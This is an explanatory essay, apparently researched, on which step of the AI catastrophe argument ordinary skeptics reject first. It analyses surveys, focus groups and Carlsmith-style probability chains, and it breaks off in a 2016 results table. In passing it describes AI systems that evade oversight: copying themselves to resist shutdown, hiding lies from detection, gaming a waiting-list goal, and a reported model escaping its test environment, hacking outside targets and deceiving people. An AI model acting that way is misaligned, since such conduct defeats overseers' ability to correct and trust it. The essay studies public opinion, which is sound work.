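# Which Step of the AI Catastrophe Argument Ordinary Skeptics Reject First

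## The argument in five steps and three ways to find the weakest

The argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a human catastrophe is roughly that people will build machines more capable than themselves, those machines will pursue aims that people do not share, and people will be unable to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, among others, have published versions of it since 2008. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the conclusion as a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by AI researchers, executives and other public figures. The statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

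A few days later Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a sample of US adults about the CAIS statement. It estimated that 59 percent of US adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Those 26 percent are skeptics in the sense that they disagree that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a priority. Other surveys identify skeptics by asking who thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely. The CAIS statement gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so we can learn very little from people's disagreement about which part of the reasoning they find unconvincing.

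### The steps, and two claims beyond them

In full, the reasoning has five steps.

1. Capability: AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. An example would be a system that plans a company's strategy, or directs a laboratory's research, better than the best people in the field. (Writers keep the word "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses the best people at nearly all such tasks.)
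2. Timelines: such AI may come soon enough to need action now. Someone who expects it within ten years will want safety rules today, while someone who expects it in the year 2300 may not.
3. Goal-directedness: AI systems will act to bring about particular outcomes, whether or not they are conscious. A system with the job of raising sales might plan a campaign, buy advertising and change the plan when it fails, and feel nothing at all.
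4. Misalignment: an AI's goals may differ from what its makers or humanity want. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of developers who penalize a system for lying and so teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect.
5. Uncontrollability: people could not correct or switch off such an AI in time. It might, for instance, have copied itself onto thousands of machines in several countries before anyone noticed a problem.

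In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) state almost the same reasoning in four lines and list objections to it. The objections are that AI systems' goals may mostly be harmless to people, that it is unclear whether greater competence beats every other form of power in the end, and that the reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which are more competent than individuals and have not taken over. Some of their other nine arguments, such as the worry that AI will speed up the invention of catastrophic weapons, don't require AI to have aims of its own. So a person can reject goal-directedness outright and still be afraid of AI.

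Timelines differ from the other four steps because, as Carlsmith points out, his main arguments do not require the machines to arrive by any particular date. He chose 2070 as his horizon because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. Someone who thinks the machines are 150 years away can accept the other four steps and still believe the danger is real, while having a reason to wait. The case for acting now does depend on the date, and also on how long preparation takes. If making such systems safe takes forty years and they arrive in fifty, the work must start within ten.

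Skeptics may also accept all five steps but dispute two further claims, that losing control would mean extinction and that the risk deserves priority. On the first, Carlsmith argues only for an "existential catastrophe", meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive. Grace and Young mention a relevant objection, that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out. The second claim is a judgment about what matters and what else needs doing, so a forecast can't settle it. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent may still rank climate change higher, while someone who puts it at 1 percent may think nothing is more urgent.

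### How a chain of claims multiplies

Carlsmith's report is useful because he assigned a probability to each premise. His six premises do not match the five steps one for one (the first combines capability, timelines and part of goal-directedness), but the structure is the same. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. He multiplied the six to get the probability that all the premises are true.

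| Premise (by 2070) | Rating, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power over humans would gain it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
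| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Four of the six ratings are above even odds and none is below 40 percent, yet the conclusion comes out at about 5 percent. A person can therefore consistently call the catastrophe unlikely while finding every step fairly plausible and rejecting none. Carlsmith treated the figure as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

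Other people doubt different steps of the same argument. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports how superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, rated his premises for the company Good Judgment. Their combined ratings in May 2023 were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent. They were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less confident about the last three. They doubted the fifth most, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to humanity permanently losing power.

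How an author divides the argument also affects which step looks weakest. In Carlsmith's own ratings, the difficulty of building safe systems and the final loss of power tie for weakest at 40 percent. But in an appendix he restates the argument with three premises, rated at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The weakest is now that misaligned systems would disempower people on a catastrophic scale, because it combines doubts that the longer version spreads over three premises. Other authors divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Similarly, a public survey with four questions about control and one about capability could make doubts about control look mild by dividing them among the four questions.

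Carlsmith himself lists three objections to multiplying the premises' probabilities. People may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so carry their doubts about them into the later ratings. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. The superforecasters' answers give these objections some support, since their ratings multiply to about 0.2 percent, but they gave the whole chain a probability of 1 percent. Part of that gap may arise because the medians for separate premises need not multiply to the median for the whole. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a more basic complaint, that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe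 is extremely unlikely. In the reviewer's view, Carlsmith's framing pushes estimates down.

### Three meanings of "rejected first"

The step that skeptics "reject first" could be the one they most often object to unprompted, the one they rate least likely assuming the earlier steps are true, or the one where changing their minds would most change their conclusion. For some people, all three are the same step.

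Maria, an invented respondent, says AI does not worry her because it is all fifty years off, which is an objection about timelines. When asked how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true, she gives capability 80 percent, timelines 40, goal-directedness 30, misalignment 50 and uncontrollability 10. Her lowest rating by far is for uncontrollability, which she did not mention. If we leave out timelines and assume that her other ratings do not depend on the date, her ratings imply a 1.2 percent chance that the danger is real (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1). The chance that it is both real and near enough to need action now is 40 percent of that, or about 0.5 percent.

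Suppose next that Maria reads the best available case that a shutdown could fail. She has worked in a data center and strongly trusts that cutting the power would work, so her rating for uncontrollability rises only from 10 to 12 percent, and the 1.2 percent becomes 1.4. Suppose instead that she watches a convincing demonstration of an AI system pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Her rating for goal-directedness doubles to 60 percent, and the 1.2 percent becomes 2.4. News of faster progress would not change the 1.2 percent, although it would raise the smaller figure. So Maria volunteers timelines and gives uncontrollability the lowest rating, but evidence about goal-directedness would move her most.

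Raising one step from probability *p* to probability *q*, with the others fixed, multiplies the conclusion by *q*/*p*. If someone could make Maria certain of any one step, choosing her lowest-rated step would always raise her conclusion the most, since going from 10 percent to 100 multiplies it by ten. But real evidence rarely makes anyone certain, and some beliefs change more easily than others, so the lowest-rated step may not be the most influential one. Changing one step may also change another. If Maria had never properly pictured an AI with aims of its own when she gave uncontrollability 10 percent, the demonstration might raise that rating too, say to 20 percent, and her conclusion would go to 4.8 percent.

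### Which studies measure which meaning

Open-ended questions measure what people volunteer, without suggesting answers to them. For example, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the written explanations of 342 people who disagreed. The weakness of this method is after-the-fact reasoning, in which a person reacts first, perhaps with a feeling that talk of extinction belongs in films, and then finds a sensible-sounding reason. The person may sincerely believe the reason, but rebutting it will not change their view, because the view never depended on it. Rethink Priorities raises this problem and adds that people may have several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and keep objecting after the one they mentioned is rebutted. Maria's "fifty years off" could be an example of either problem.

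To find the step that people rate lowest, researchers use a battery of ratings, a series of questions that asks about each claim in the same format. But most polls ask about each claim separately, without telling people to assume the earlier ones are true, and this can point to the wrong step. For example, a person might give AI a 10 percent chance of ever surpassing people, and a 90 percent chance of escaping their control if it does. If a separate question asks how likely AI is to surpass people and then escape their control, he should answer 9 percent. That answer makes him look most skeptical about control, when nearly all of his doubt is about capability.

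Acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a survey puts to them or call it likely, also distorts ratings. In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 61 percent called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence and 63 percent called it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 percent must have said both. If acquiescence inflates all ratings about equally, it distorts comparisons between steps less than the level of any one rating. The answer format also affects responses. When Rethink Priorities offered a verbal scale in one survey, it estimated that 66 percent of US adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in a later survey, the median answer was 15 percent, and it estimated that only 13 percent of adults would have chosen exactly zero.

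Experiments come closest to measuring what would change a conclusion. Researchers randomly assign people to read a case for one step, a case for another, or something irrelevant, then compare how likely each group thinks a catastrophe is. An easier substitute is to ask people about their own changes of mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and included questions on how exposure to different safety arguments shifts their views. Forecasting researchers have a more exact version. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to collect 75 questions whose answers would shift the interviewees' beliefs about AI risk. They then estimated each question's "value of information" about human extinction, which weighs a possible change of belief by the chance that it will happen.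 A discovery that would triple someone's estimate of the risk therefore counts for little if that person thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of being made.

A question that scores well on this kind of measure is a "crux", and the hunt for cruxes can rule steps out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven concerned specialists gave almost the same chance that AI would exceed people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100: 90 percent for the median skeptic and 88 for the median concerned participant. Their chances of an existential catastrophe from AI by that date were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. By the *q*/*p* rule, making the skeptics certain of such AI would lift 0.12 only to about 0.13. (The groups did disagree about how long AI would take to get far beyond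 people in everything.)

Experiments are also ambiguous, because they test a piece of writing along with a step in the argument. If a passage about failed shutdowns persuades nobody, readers may be impossible to persuade on that step, or the passage may be bad. To find out which, researchers need to test several passages on the same step, preferably by different writers.

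## The reasons skeptics give in their own words

For its 2023 study of people who disagree with the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and accepted nobody who had taken its earlier AI surveys. Each person read the statement, chose a level of agreement and briefly explained the choice. In all, 342 people disagreed, and the study concerns their explanations. (The researchers did not formally sort the comments of the others. Many who agreed simply repeated that AI was risky.)

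Lance Bush sorted the explanations into recurring themes, and David Moss then reviewed and recoded them. An explanation could count under several themes, but only for what the person had explicitly written. Someone who wrote that AI is nothing to worry about would not have counted as denying extinction, although the remark seems to imply it.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | People, roughly | What it most naturally disputes |
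|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | The claim that the risk deserves priority |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | The claim that losing control would mean extinction |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | Timelines |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | Uncontrollability |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | No step; at most the priority |
| Not capable | 5.0% | 17 | Goal-directedness |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | No step |
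| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | Uncontrollability |

In the study, 7.9 percent mentioned both "not yet" and "other priorities", the most common combination. Some summaries mistakenly give that figure as the share who said "not yet". If we count each person once, 49.7 percent of the skeptics said that other problems matter more, that AI is not a threat yet, or both.

On the plainest reading, the two most common objections concern the two further claims, about extinction and priority, rather than any of the five steps. Among the steps, skeptics bring up timelines most often, more than twice as often as uncontrollability. But many of the answers that Rethink Priorities printed fit this reading badly.

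### Where the answers fit in the argument

"Other priorities" covers at least three different opinions. Some people thought the danger might be real but ranked it below something else, like the person who wrote "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI". Others thought the danger was small, and one wrote "It's not nuclear war bad". Others objected to the timeline. One answer calls climate change a closer problem and adds that "AI being that powerful is a ways off". The first opinion is common among the wider public. In a poll of US voters by The Argument (2026), an online magazine, 27 percent called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

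Answers under "not extinction" are often hard to match to a step of the argument because many of them only deny the conclusion. A person who writes that AI won't wipe us out might think that machines will never be clever enough, that they won't try to harm anyone, or that some people would survive. Few said which they meant. Only 1.5 percent of the skeptics combined this theme with "not yet", and another 1.5 percent combined it with "not capable". Some who did explain their answer accepted other dangers from AI. One saw "much more danger from governments around the world" that use the technology on their own people than from a rogue machine. That person does not dispute that AI is powerful, and doubts only that it would act by itself.

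The "Not yet" theme is harder to place than its name suggests, because some answers make a forecast while many of the printed ones describe only what AI could do in 2023. One forecast saw no extinction-level threat "within the next century". Another person remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. One person complained, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and concluded that we did not seem close. Another answer came closer to denying that AI could have the capability than to guessing when it would arrive. That person expected that AI would probably never be in a position to cause an extinction directly, partly because of its hallucinations, the false statements that such systems make up.

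Rethink Priorities found it striking that so many people went straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry about it now". That inference needs another premise, and people who gave the same answer could have had different ones in mind. Perhaps they assumed that AI would stay weak for a long time, which is a claim about timelines. Or perhaps they assumed that if AI became dangerous, people would notice and engineers and governments would deal with it quickly, which is a claim about control.

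Skeptics who say "not yet" may also be making a judgment about priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked AI experts to rate the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that meets the capability step.) The survey follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification of objections and lists this statement under priority rather than among the technical objections. That makes sense, because "worth worrying about" implies a comparison with other uses of one's attention. But the statement also includes a forecast that AGI is far away, so someone could agree with it for either reason.

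### "It will only do as programed"

The "control" theme is the hardest to assign. Rethink Priorities printed ten of the roughly thirty answers, and only one of those ten clearly mentions switching a system off. That respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, objected directly to the idea that AI would be uncontrollable and could not see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Two others were confident only if AI is regulated or handled carefully from the start, so they seem to accept that carelessness could lead to trouble.

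Most of the rest were some version of "It will only do as programed". A skeptic who says this could be rejecting any of three steps. They could mean that a computer carries out instructions and never works toward anything, which denies goal-directedness. They could mean that an AI may well have goals, but only the ones its programmers chose, which denies misalignment. Or they could mean that whoever wrote the program can always rewrite it, which denies uncontrollability.

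A follow-up question would often tell these objections apart. Suppose a hospital gives an AI system the job of shortening its waiting list, and someone suggests that the system might delete patients from the list. One skeptic replies that a computer would never come up with such a trick, another that competent programmers would have ruled it out, and a third that the staff would quickly notice and put the names back. All three could have written the same sentence in the survey, but each would need a different argument to change their mind. The survey had no follow-up questions, so we can only guess which objection a respondent meant.

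The belief is common well outside this group of skeptics. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agree that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". In 2023, 8.8 percent of skeptics raised control as a reason. One reason for the gap is surely that agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of it, and some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Another is that people can hold this belief without being skeptics, because they may still fear what humans will tell AI to do.

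The label "not capable" is a little misleading. All five printed answers under it mention sentience, consciousness, emotion or free thought, but only some mention intelligence. One person wrote that "it seems unlikely for AI to have a reason to take over" because AI systems do not experience actual emotion. This is an objection to goal-directedness, although the argument's version of that step does not require feelings. Another person said in one sentence that no computer was intelligent enough and that none was close to becoming sentient. Such people may treat intelligence and consciousness as a single property, in which case capability and goal-directedness are not separate steps for them.

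We can learn little about the steps from the remaining themes. Some people who mentioned AI's benefits accepted that it was dangerous and needed control, some denied the danger, and some just disliked pessimism ("I think AI technology should be embraced"). In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 48 percent of respondents leaned toward thinking that AI would do more good than harm, so many more people share this optimism than use it as a reason to reject the CAIS statement. Those who mentioned science fiction were mostly explaining why other people are afraid. "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" could be a fair criticism of someone's reasons for believing in AI catastrophe even if every step is true. The two people who said that AI has no body doubted that it could carry out a takeover, which is closest to an objection to uncontrollability.

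### How the ranking changes

The leading step depends on how we resolve these ambiguities. The table compares only the five steps and leaves out the two further claims.

| How to read the answers | Step raised most | Next |
|---|---|---|
| "Not yet" is about timelines; "control" is about uncontrollability | Timelines, 21.6% | Uncontrollability, about 9% |
| "Not yet" means AI is too weak; "control" is about uncontrollability | Capability, at least 21.6% | Uncontrollability, about 9% |
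| "Not yet" is about priority; "control" is about uncontrollability | Uncontrollability, about 9% | Goal-directedness, 5% |
| "Not yet" is about priority; "control" means AI has no goals | Goal-directedness, up to 13.8% | Uncontrollability, under 1% |

If everyone counted under "not yet" meant that AI would come late, the lead of the timelines step is fairly safe. Even if every answer about control, incapability and bodies belonged to one rival step, that step would have at most 14.4 percent. But if half of those 74 people doubted that AI would ever be good enough and only the other half thought it would come late, timelines and capability would tie at 10.8 percent each, and a single combined doubt about goals and control could overtake both.

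About 80 answers deny extinction without giving a reason, more than there are under "not yet", and they could change the ranking even more. If nearly all of those people privately believed that we could always switch the machine off, uncontrollability would come first by a wide margin. There is no particular reason to think they do, but their answers don't rule it out.

The coders had no separate theme for misalignment. They placed the clearest objection to it among the printed answers, that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways", under control. The lack of a theme doesn't show that skeptics accept misalignment, because the shares in the study add up to only 107 percent, which means the average skeptic mentioned about one theme. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent can give that as her reason without adding that she also finds the idea of an AI with strange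 goals absurd. The study therefore measures which objection comes to mind first, and gives almost no information about how many others the same person would make if asked.

### How far to trust the answers

Many readers compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and the wording of the CAIS statement must have influenced them, since it places AI risk alongside the other two. Rethink Priorities points out that people may also have understood "alongside" differently. Some may have taken it to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, others that it is in roughly the same class, and others only that it belongs on a list of serious risks. A person who rejects the comparison may still want governments to do something about AI.

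The comparison doesn't fully explain why people raised other priorities, because climate change came up particularly often and the statement doesn't mention it. Still, a statement that said only "AI could cause human extinction" would probably have drawn fewer remarks about other priorities and more about whether extinction could happen. The word "priority" may also have encouraged "not yet" objections, since a priority is something to deal with now. The statement doesn't mention machines having goals or escaping control, so the people who objected on those grounds already had an AI takeover in mind, perhaps from the news or films. Their share may be low simply because many readers weren't thinking about a takeover.

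Rethink Priorities also did not weight the sample to match the US population, and the skeptics in it were young, with a median age of 30. The younger half mentioned other priorities more often than the older half, so a sample with more older people would probably have shown a smaller lead for that theme. Even if the 342 people were a perfectly random sample, the sampling error on a share near 22 percent would be about four points either way. The gap between "not extinction" and "not yet" is only about six people, so we can't say which is really more common. The gap between "not yet" and "control" is much too large to be due to sampling error.

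People's stated reasons may still not be the real source of their opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk to the public, argues that people resist messages about extinction because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare it with. If that is right, several of the themes could come from the same reaction. A person who finds extinction unbearable to think about might write that climate change is more urgent. Someone who underestimates exponential growth might look at Siri in 2023 and feel that the danger was a century away. That person's objection would be about timelines, but it would rest on a mistake about growth, which a more impressive list of what AI can do today might not correct.

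The data are more than three years old, which may be their most serious limitation. One person who said "not yet" explained that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it" at the time, but might become a concern in a few years. Since then, some people whose only doubt was about timing may have stopped being skeptics, which would leave a smaller group with other objections. Others may have kept their conclusion but found a new reason for it. A new survey that asked skeptics the same question could distinguish these possibilities.

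### Later surveys, interviews and focus groups

No survey, interview study or focus group from 2025 or 2026 repeats the design. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 25 percent of US adults were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all" that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac did not ask them why. At that rate, a sample as large as the one in 2023 would include about 275 such people to ask.

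The Pew Research Center came closest to collecting skeptics' reasons. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high or low to give their main reason in their own words. Only 6 percent rated the risks as low or very low, which the researchers judged too small a sample to analyze. Among the 57 percent who rated the risks as high, 17 percent mentioned doubts about people's ability to control AI, behind the erosion of human skills and connections (27 percent) and the effect on accurate information (18 percent). Doubt about control is therefore a fairly common reason for worry, but we don't know how common confidence in control is among people who aren't worried. The question also covered every kind of risk, and the man Pew quotes on control was talking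 about slow regulation and didn't mention machines that resist being switched off.

The largest collection of interviews comes from the AI company Anthropic. For its *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025, and Claude also sorted the answers. When asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued, about 11 percent expressed no concern. They tended to describe AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt to any problems. The comparison with electricity resembles the 2023 answers about programming, since a tool has no aims of its own, and the trust in adaptation resembles the unstated premise behind many "not yet" answers.

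These are useful hints, but the interviewer had not raised the idea of an AI catastrophe, so the 11 percent were not explaining why they reject it. Only 6.7 percent of all users brought up existential risk themselves, and the other 93 percent should not be counted as skeptics, since most of them had talked about something else. The sample also consists of people who like AI enough to use it regularly, and the interview began with their hopes for it.

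Two other studies surveyed US adults but did not ask skeptics why they doubt the argument. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to questions about AI. One question quoted Elon Musk's view that AI is a "fundamental existential risk", but then asked whether people trusted Musk to manage it, so it collected opinions of Musk. In Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 403 adults rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, and superintelligence came thirteenth. The participants did not have to explain their ratings, so a low rating could reflect doubt about any step.

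Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to showing the reasons behind such ratings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In July, the message supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Musk, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Participants largely treated the danger as conjecture, and conservatives in particular were not convinced. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified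 and no longer saw warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

This evidence suggests that some unconvinced people lacked an example, and that they doubted whether the whole story had anything to do with reality more than they doubted any particular step. That would fit the many people in 2023 who denied extinction without saying why. The evidence is weak because focus groups are small and Engagious changed other parts of the message between rounds, including an open admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood. The incident also bears on several steps at once. A model that breaks out, hacks a company and deceives people shows capability, pursues something its makers did not want and evades their control, so we can't tell from the participants' reaction which of those they had doubted before.

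## Surveys that rate every step with the same people

Researchers can avoid guessing which step a comment refers to by asking the same people about each step. Among recent national polls, Yahoo/YouGov's poll of 23 to 27 October 2025 comes closest to this. In it, 1,770 US adults rated how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
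|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| AI will manage every intellectual task that people can do | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

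The first two predictions are about capability, the fourth is about uncontrollability, and the last is the conclusion of the argument in its most extreme form. No prediction covers goal-directedness or misalignment, and none has a deadline, so the poll doesn't measure beliefs about timelines. The answers are also too inconsistent for us to trust a comparison between doubts about capability and doubts about control, even though the percentages are similar. 36 percent thought it unlikely that AI will perform any intellectual task, and 37 percent thought it unlikely that AI will become too advanced to control.

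### Answers that clash

The totals for "never surpass human intelligence" and "too advanced to control" add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of people must have called both likely. If the two answers were unrelated, about 38 percent would have called both likely.

Some of these people may have had a consistent view, since a computer virus can be hard to control without being clever. The prediction, however, specifies an AI that is out of control because it is so intellectually advanced. Others may have used "somewhat likely" for anything with a decent chance of happening, and so could apply it to two predictions that can't both come true. Only 22 and 25 percent called the two predictions "very likely", so possibly nobody gave that answer to both. The first prediction also contains two claims, and a person might have agreed that AI will continue to improve without thinking hard about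 the rest.

Acquiescence is probably part of the explanation too, and another pair of answers supports this. Just before the predictions, respondents were asked what effect AI would have on humanity, and 47 percent chose "mostly negative". Then 53 percent said AI was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 6 percent called that likely without having called the effect mostly negative. This may be partly because 13 percent had answered "not sure" about the effect, while the predictions offered no such option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side.

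We can roughly estimate how much acquiescence could matter by assuming that 24 percent of people called everything likely, and that the other 76 percent answered carefully and never gave both clashing answers. In that case, 38 percent of the careful people would expect AI to destroy humanity, compared with 53 percent of the full sample.

In the published totals, belief in capability looks strong if we use the prediction about any intellectual task (64 percent called it likely) and weak if we use the one about never surpassing people (only 39 percent called it unlikely). Among the careful people, the figures become 53 and 51 percent. The gap almost disappears because a habit of agreeing inflates measured belief in capability when the statement favors it and deflates it when the statement denies it. The 24 percent is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher, or lower if many people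 had one of the consistent views above. Still, reversing a statement in a poll can make capability look like either the most accepted step or the most doubted one.

### Why the totals can't show what skeptics reject

The skeptics in this poll are the 47 percent, or about 830 people, who thought it unlikely that AI will destroy humanity. At least a fifth of them still expected AI to become too advanced to control. Overall, 63 percent of respondents expected this loss of control. Even if that included all 53 percent who expected destruction, the other 10 points would have to come from the skeptics, which is 21 percent of them.

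The same arithmetic gives a range for each kind of doubt.

| Answer | Smallest possible share of skeptics | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely that AI will perform any intellectual task | 0% | 77% |
| Likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence | 17% | 100% |
| Unlikely that AI will become too advanced to control | 0% | 79% |

These ranges are too wide to be of much use. Two hypothetical towns of 100 people could both match the poll's totals for capability, control and destruction, yet have very different kinds of skeptics.

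| People who doubt that... | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| AI will perform any intellectual task: skeptics (47 people) | 12 | 32 |
| AI will perform any intellectual task: everyone else (53 people) | 24 | 4 |
| AI will become too advanced to control: skeptics | 32 | 17 |
| AI will become too advanced to control: everyone else | 5 | 20 |

In Town A, most skeptics doubt that AI will escape control, and only a quarter doubt its capability. In Town B, it is the other way round. A pollster who published only the totals would report that 36 percent doubt capability and 37 percent doubt a loss of control in both towns. Both sets of answers can make sense. The 24 people in Town A who expect destruction from an AI with limited abilities may be thinking of one that is good only at designing viruses. The 20 in Town B who expect AI to destroy humanity while remaining under control may be afraid of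 what governments will do with it.

Yahoo/YouGov could mostly settle which town the United States resembles by comparing the capability and control answers of people who answered the destruction question differently. Some ambiguity would remain because the prediction about control also includes a claim about capability.

### A poll that explained its terms first

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll taken three weeks earlier, covered more of the argument. The firm gave 2,000 US adults descriptions of two kinds of AI before asking about them. It defined "expert-level AI" as performing as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

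Most respondents accepted the capability step of the argument. Three quarters thought someone will develop expert-level AI, and 67 percent thought the same of superhuman AI, while 23 percent thought something would prevent it. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organization that published the poll.

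In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67 percent expected superhuman AI, but only 39 percent rejected "never surpass human intelligence" in the Yahoo/YouGov poll the same month. So many Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds in three weeks. Bryson Gillette had just told people that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and it asked how the development would go, which may have made development seem like the default. This 28-point gap between two measures of capability is larger than any gap between predictions in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. A ranking of the steps that uses one poll for capability and another for control could therefore easily result from differences in wording.

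The descriptions also combine steps. The poll described expert-level AI to respondents as "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals". Someone who thinks computers will become brilliant but never pursue goals would have to answer that this kind of AI isn't coming, and the poll would count their doubt about goal-directedness as a doubt about capability.

Respondents also rated, from 0 to 100, the chance that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. About two thirds gave a figure of 61 or more. The question is close to a conditional rating, because it asks people to suppose that advanced AI exists without proper safeguards. The remaining third can't be relying on good safeguards, so they may doubt that such AI would do anything harmful, or think the harm would fall short of "significant harm to humanity".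 But the answers don't isolate a step, because people could have been thinking of mass unemployment or automated weapons, which the poll had already listed as risks. The word "proper" also pushes people toward a high number, because many would conclude that a system's safeguards weren't proper if it did great harm.

Bryson Gillette asked whether loss of control and human extinction were good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI. It found that 66 percent considered "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason and 23 percent considered it a bad one, and the figures for extinction were the same. These answers don't measure how likely people think either outcome is. Someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance may still consider it an excellent reason not to build superhuman AI, and someone who is certain that AI will escape control may welcome it.

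The poll did find one step that people doubted even though its own text supported it. Its description of superhuman AI says many AI researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents expected the transition to be that quick. An experiment nine years earlier, with a very different group of people, found a similar result.

### The 2016 experiment

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander openly invited his readers to read an essay and answer questions about AI risk. About 3,000 people took part. The last digit of their birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names. About half the participants also answered the questions before reading, so he could measure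 changes.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After | Change | Closest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 | Capability and timelines |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 | Capability |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 | None; it affects how much time people have to react |
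| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 | Misalignment |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 | Uncontrollability |

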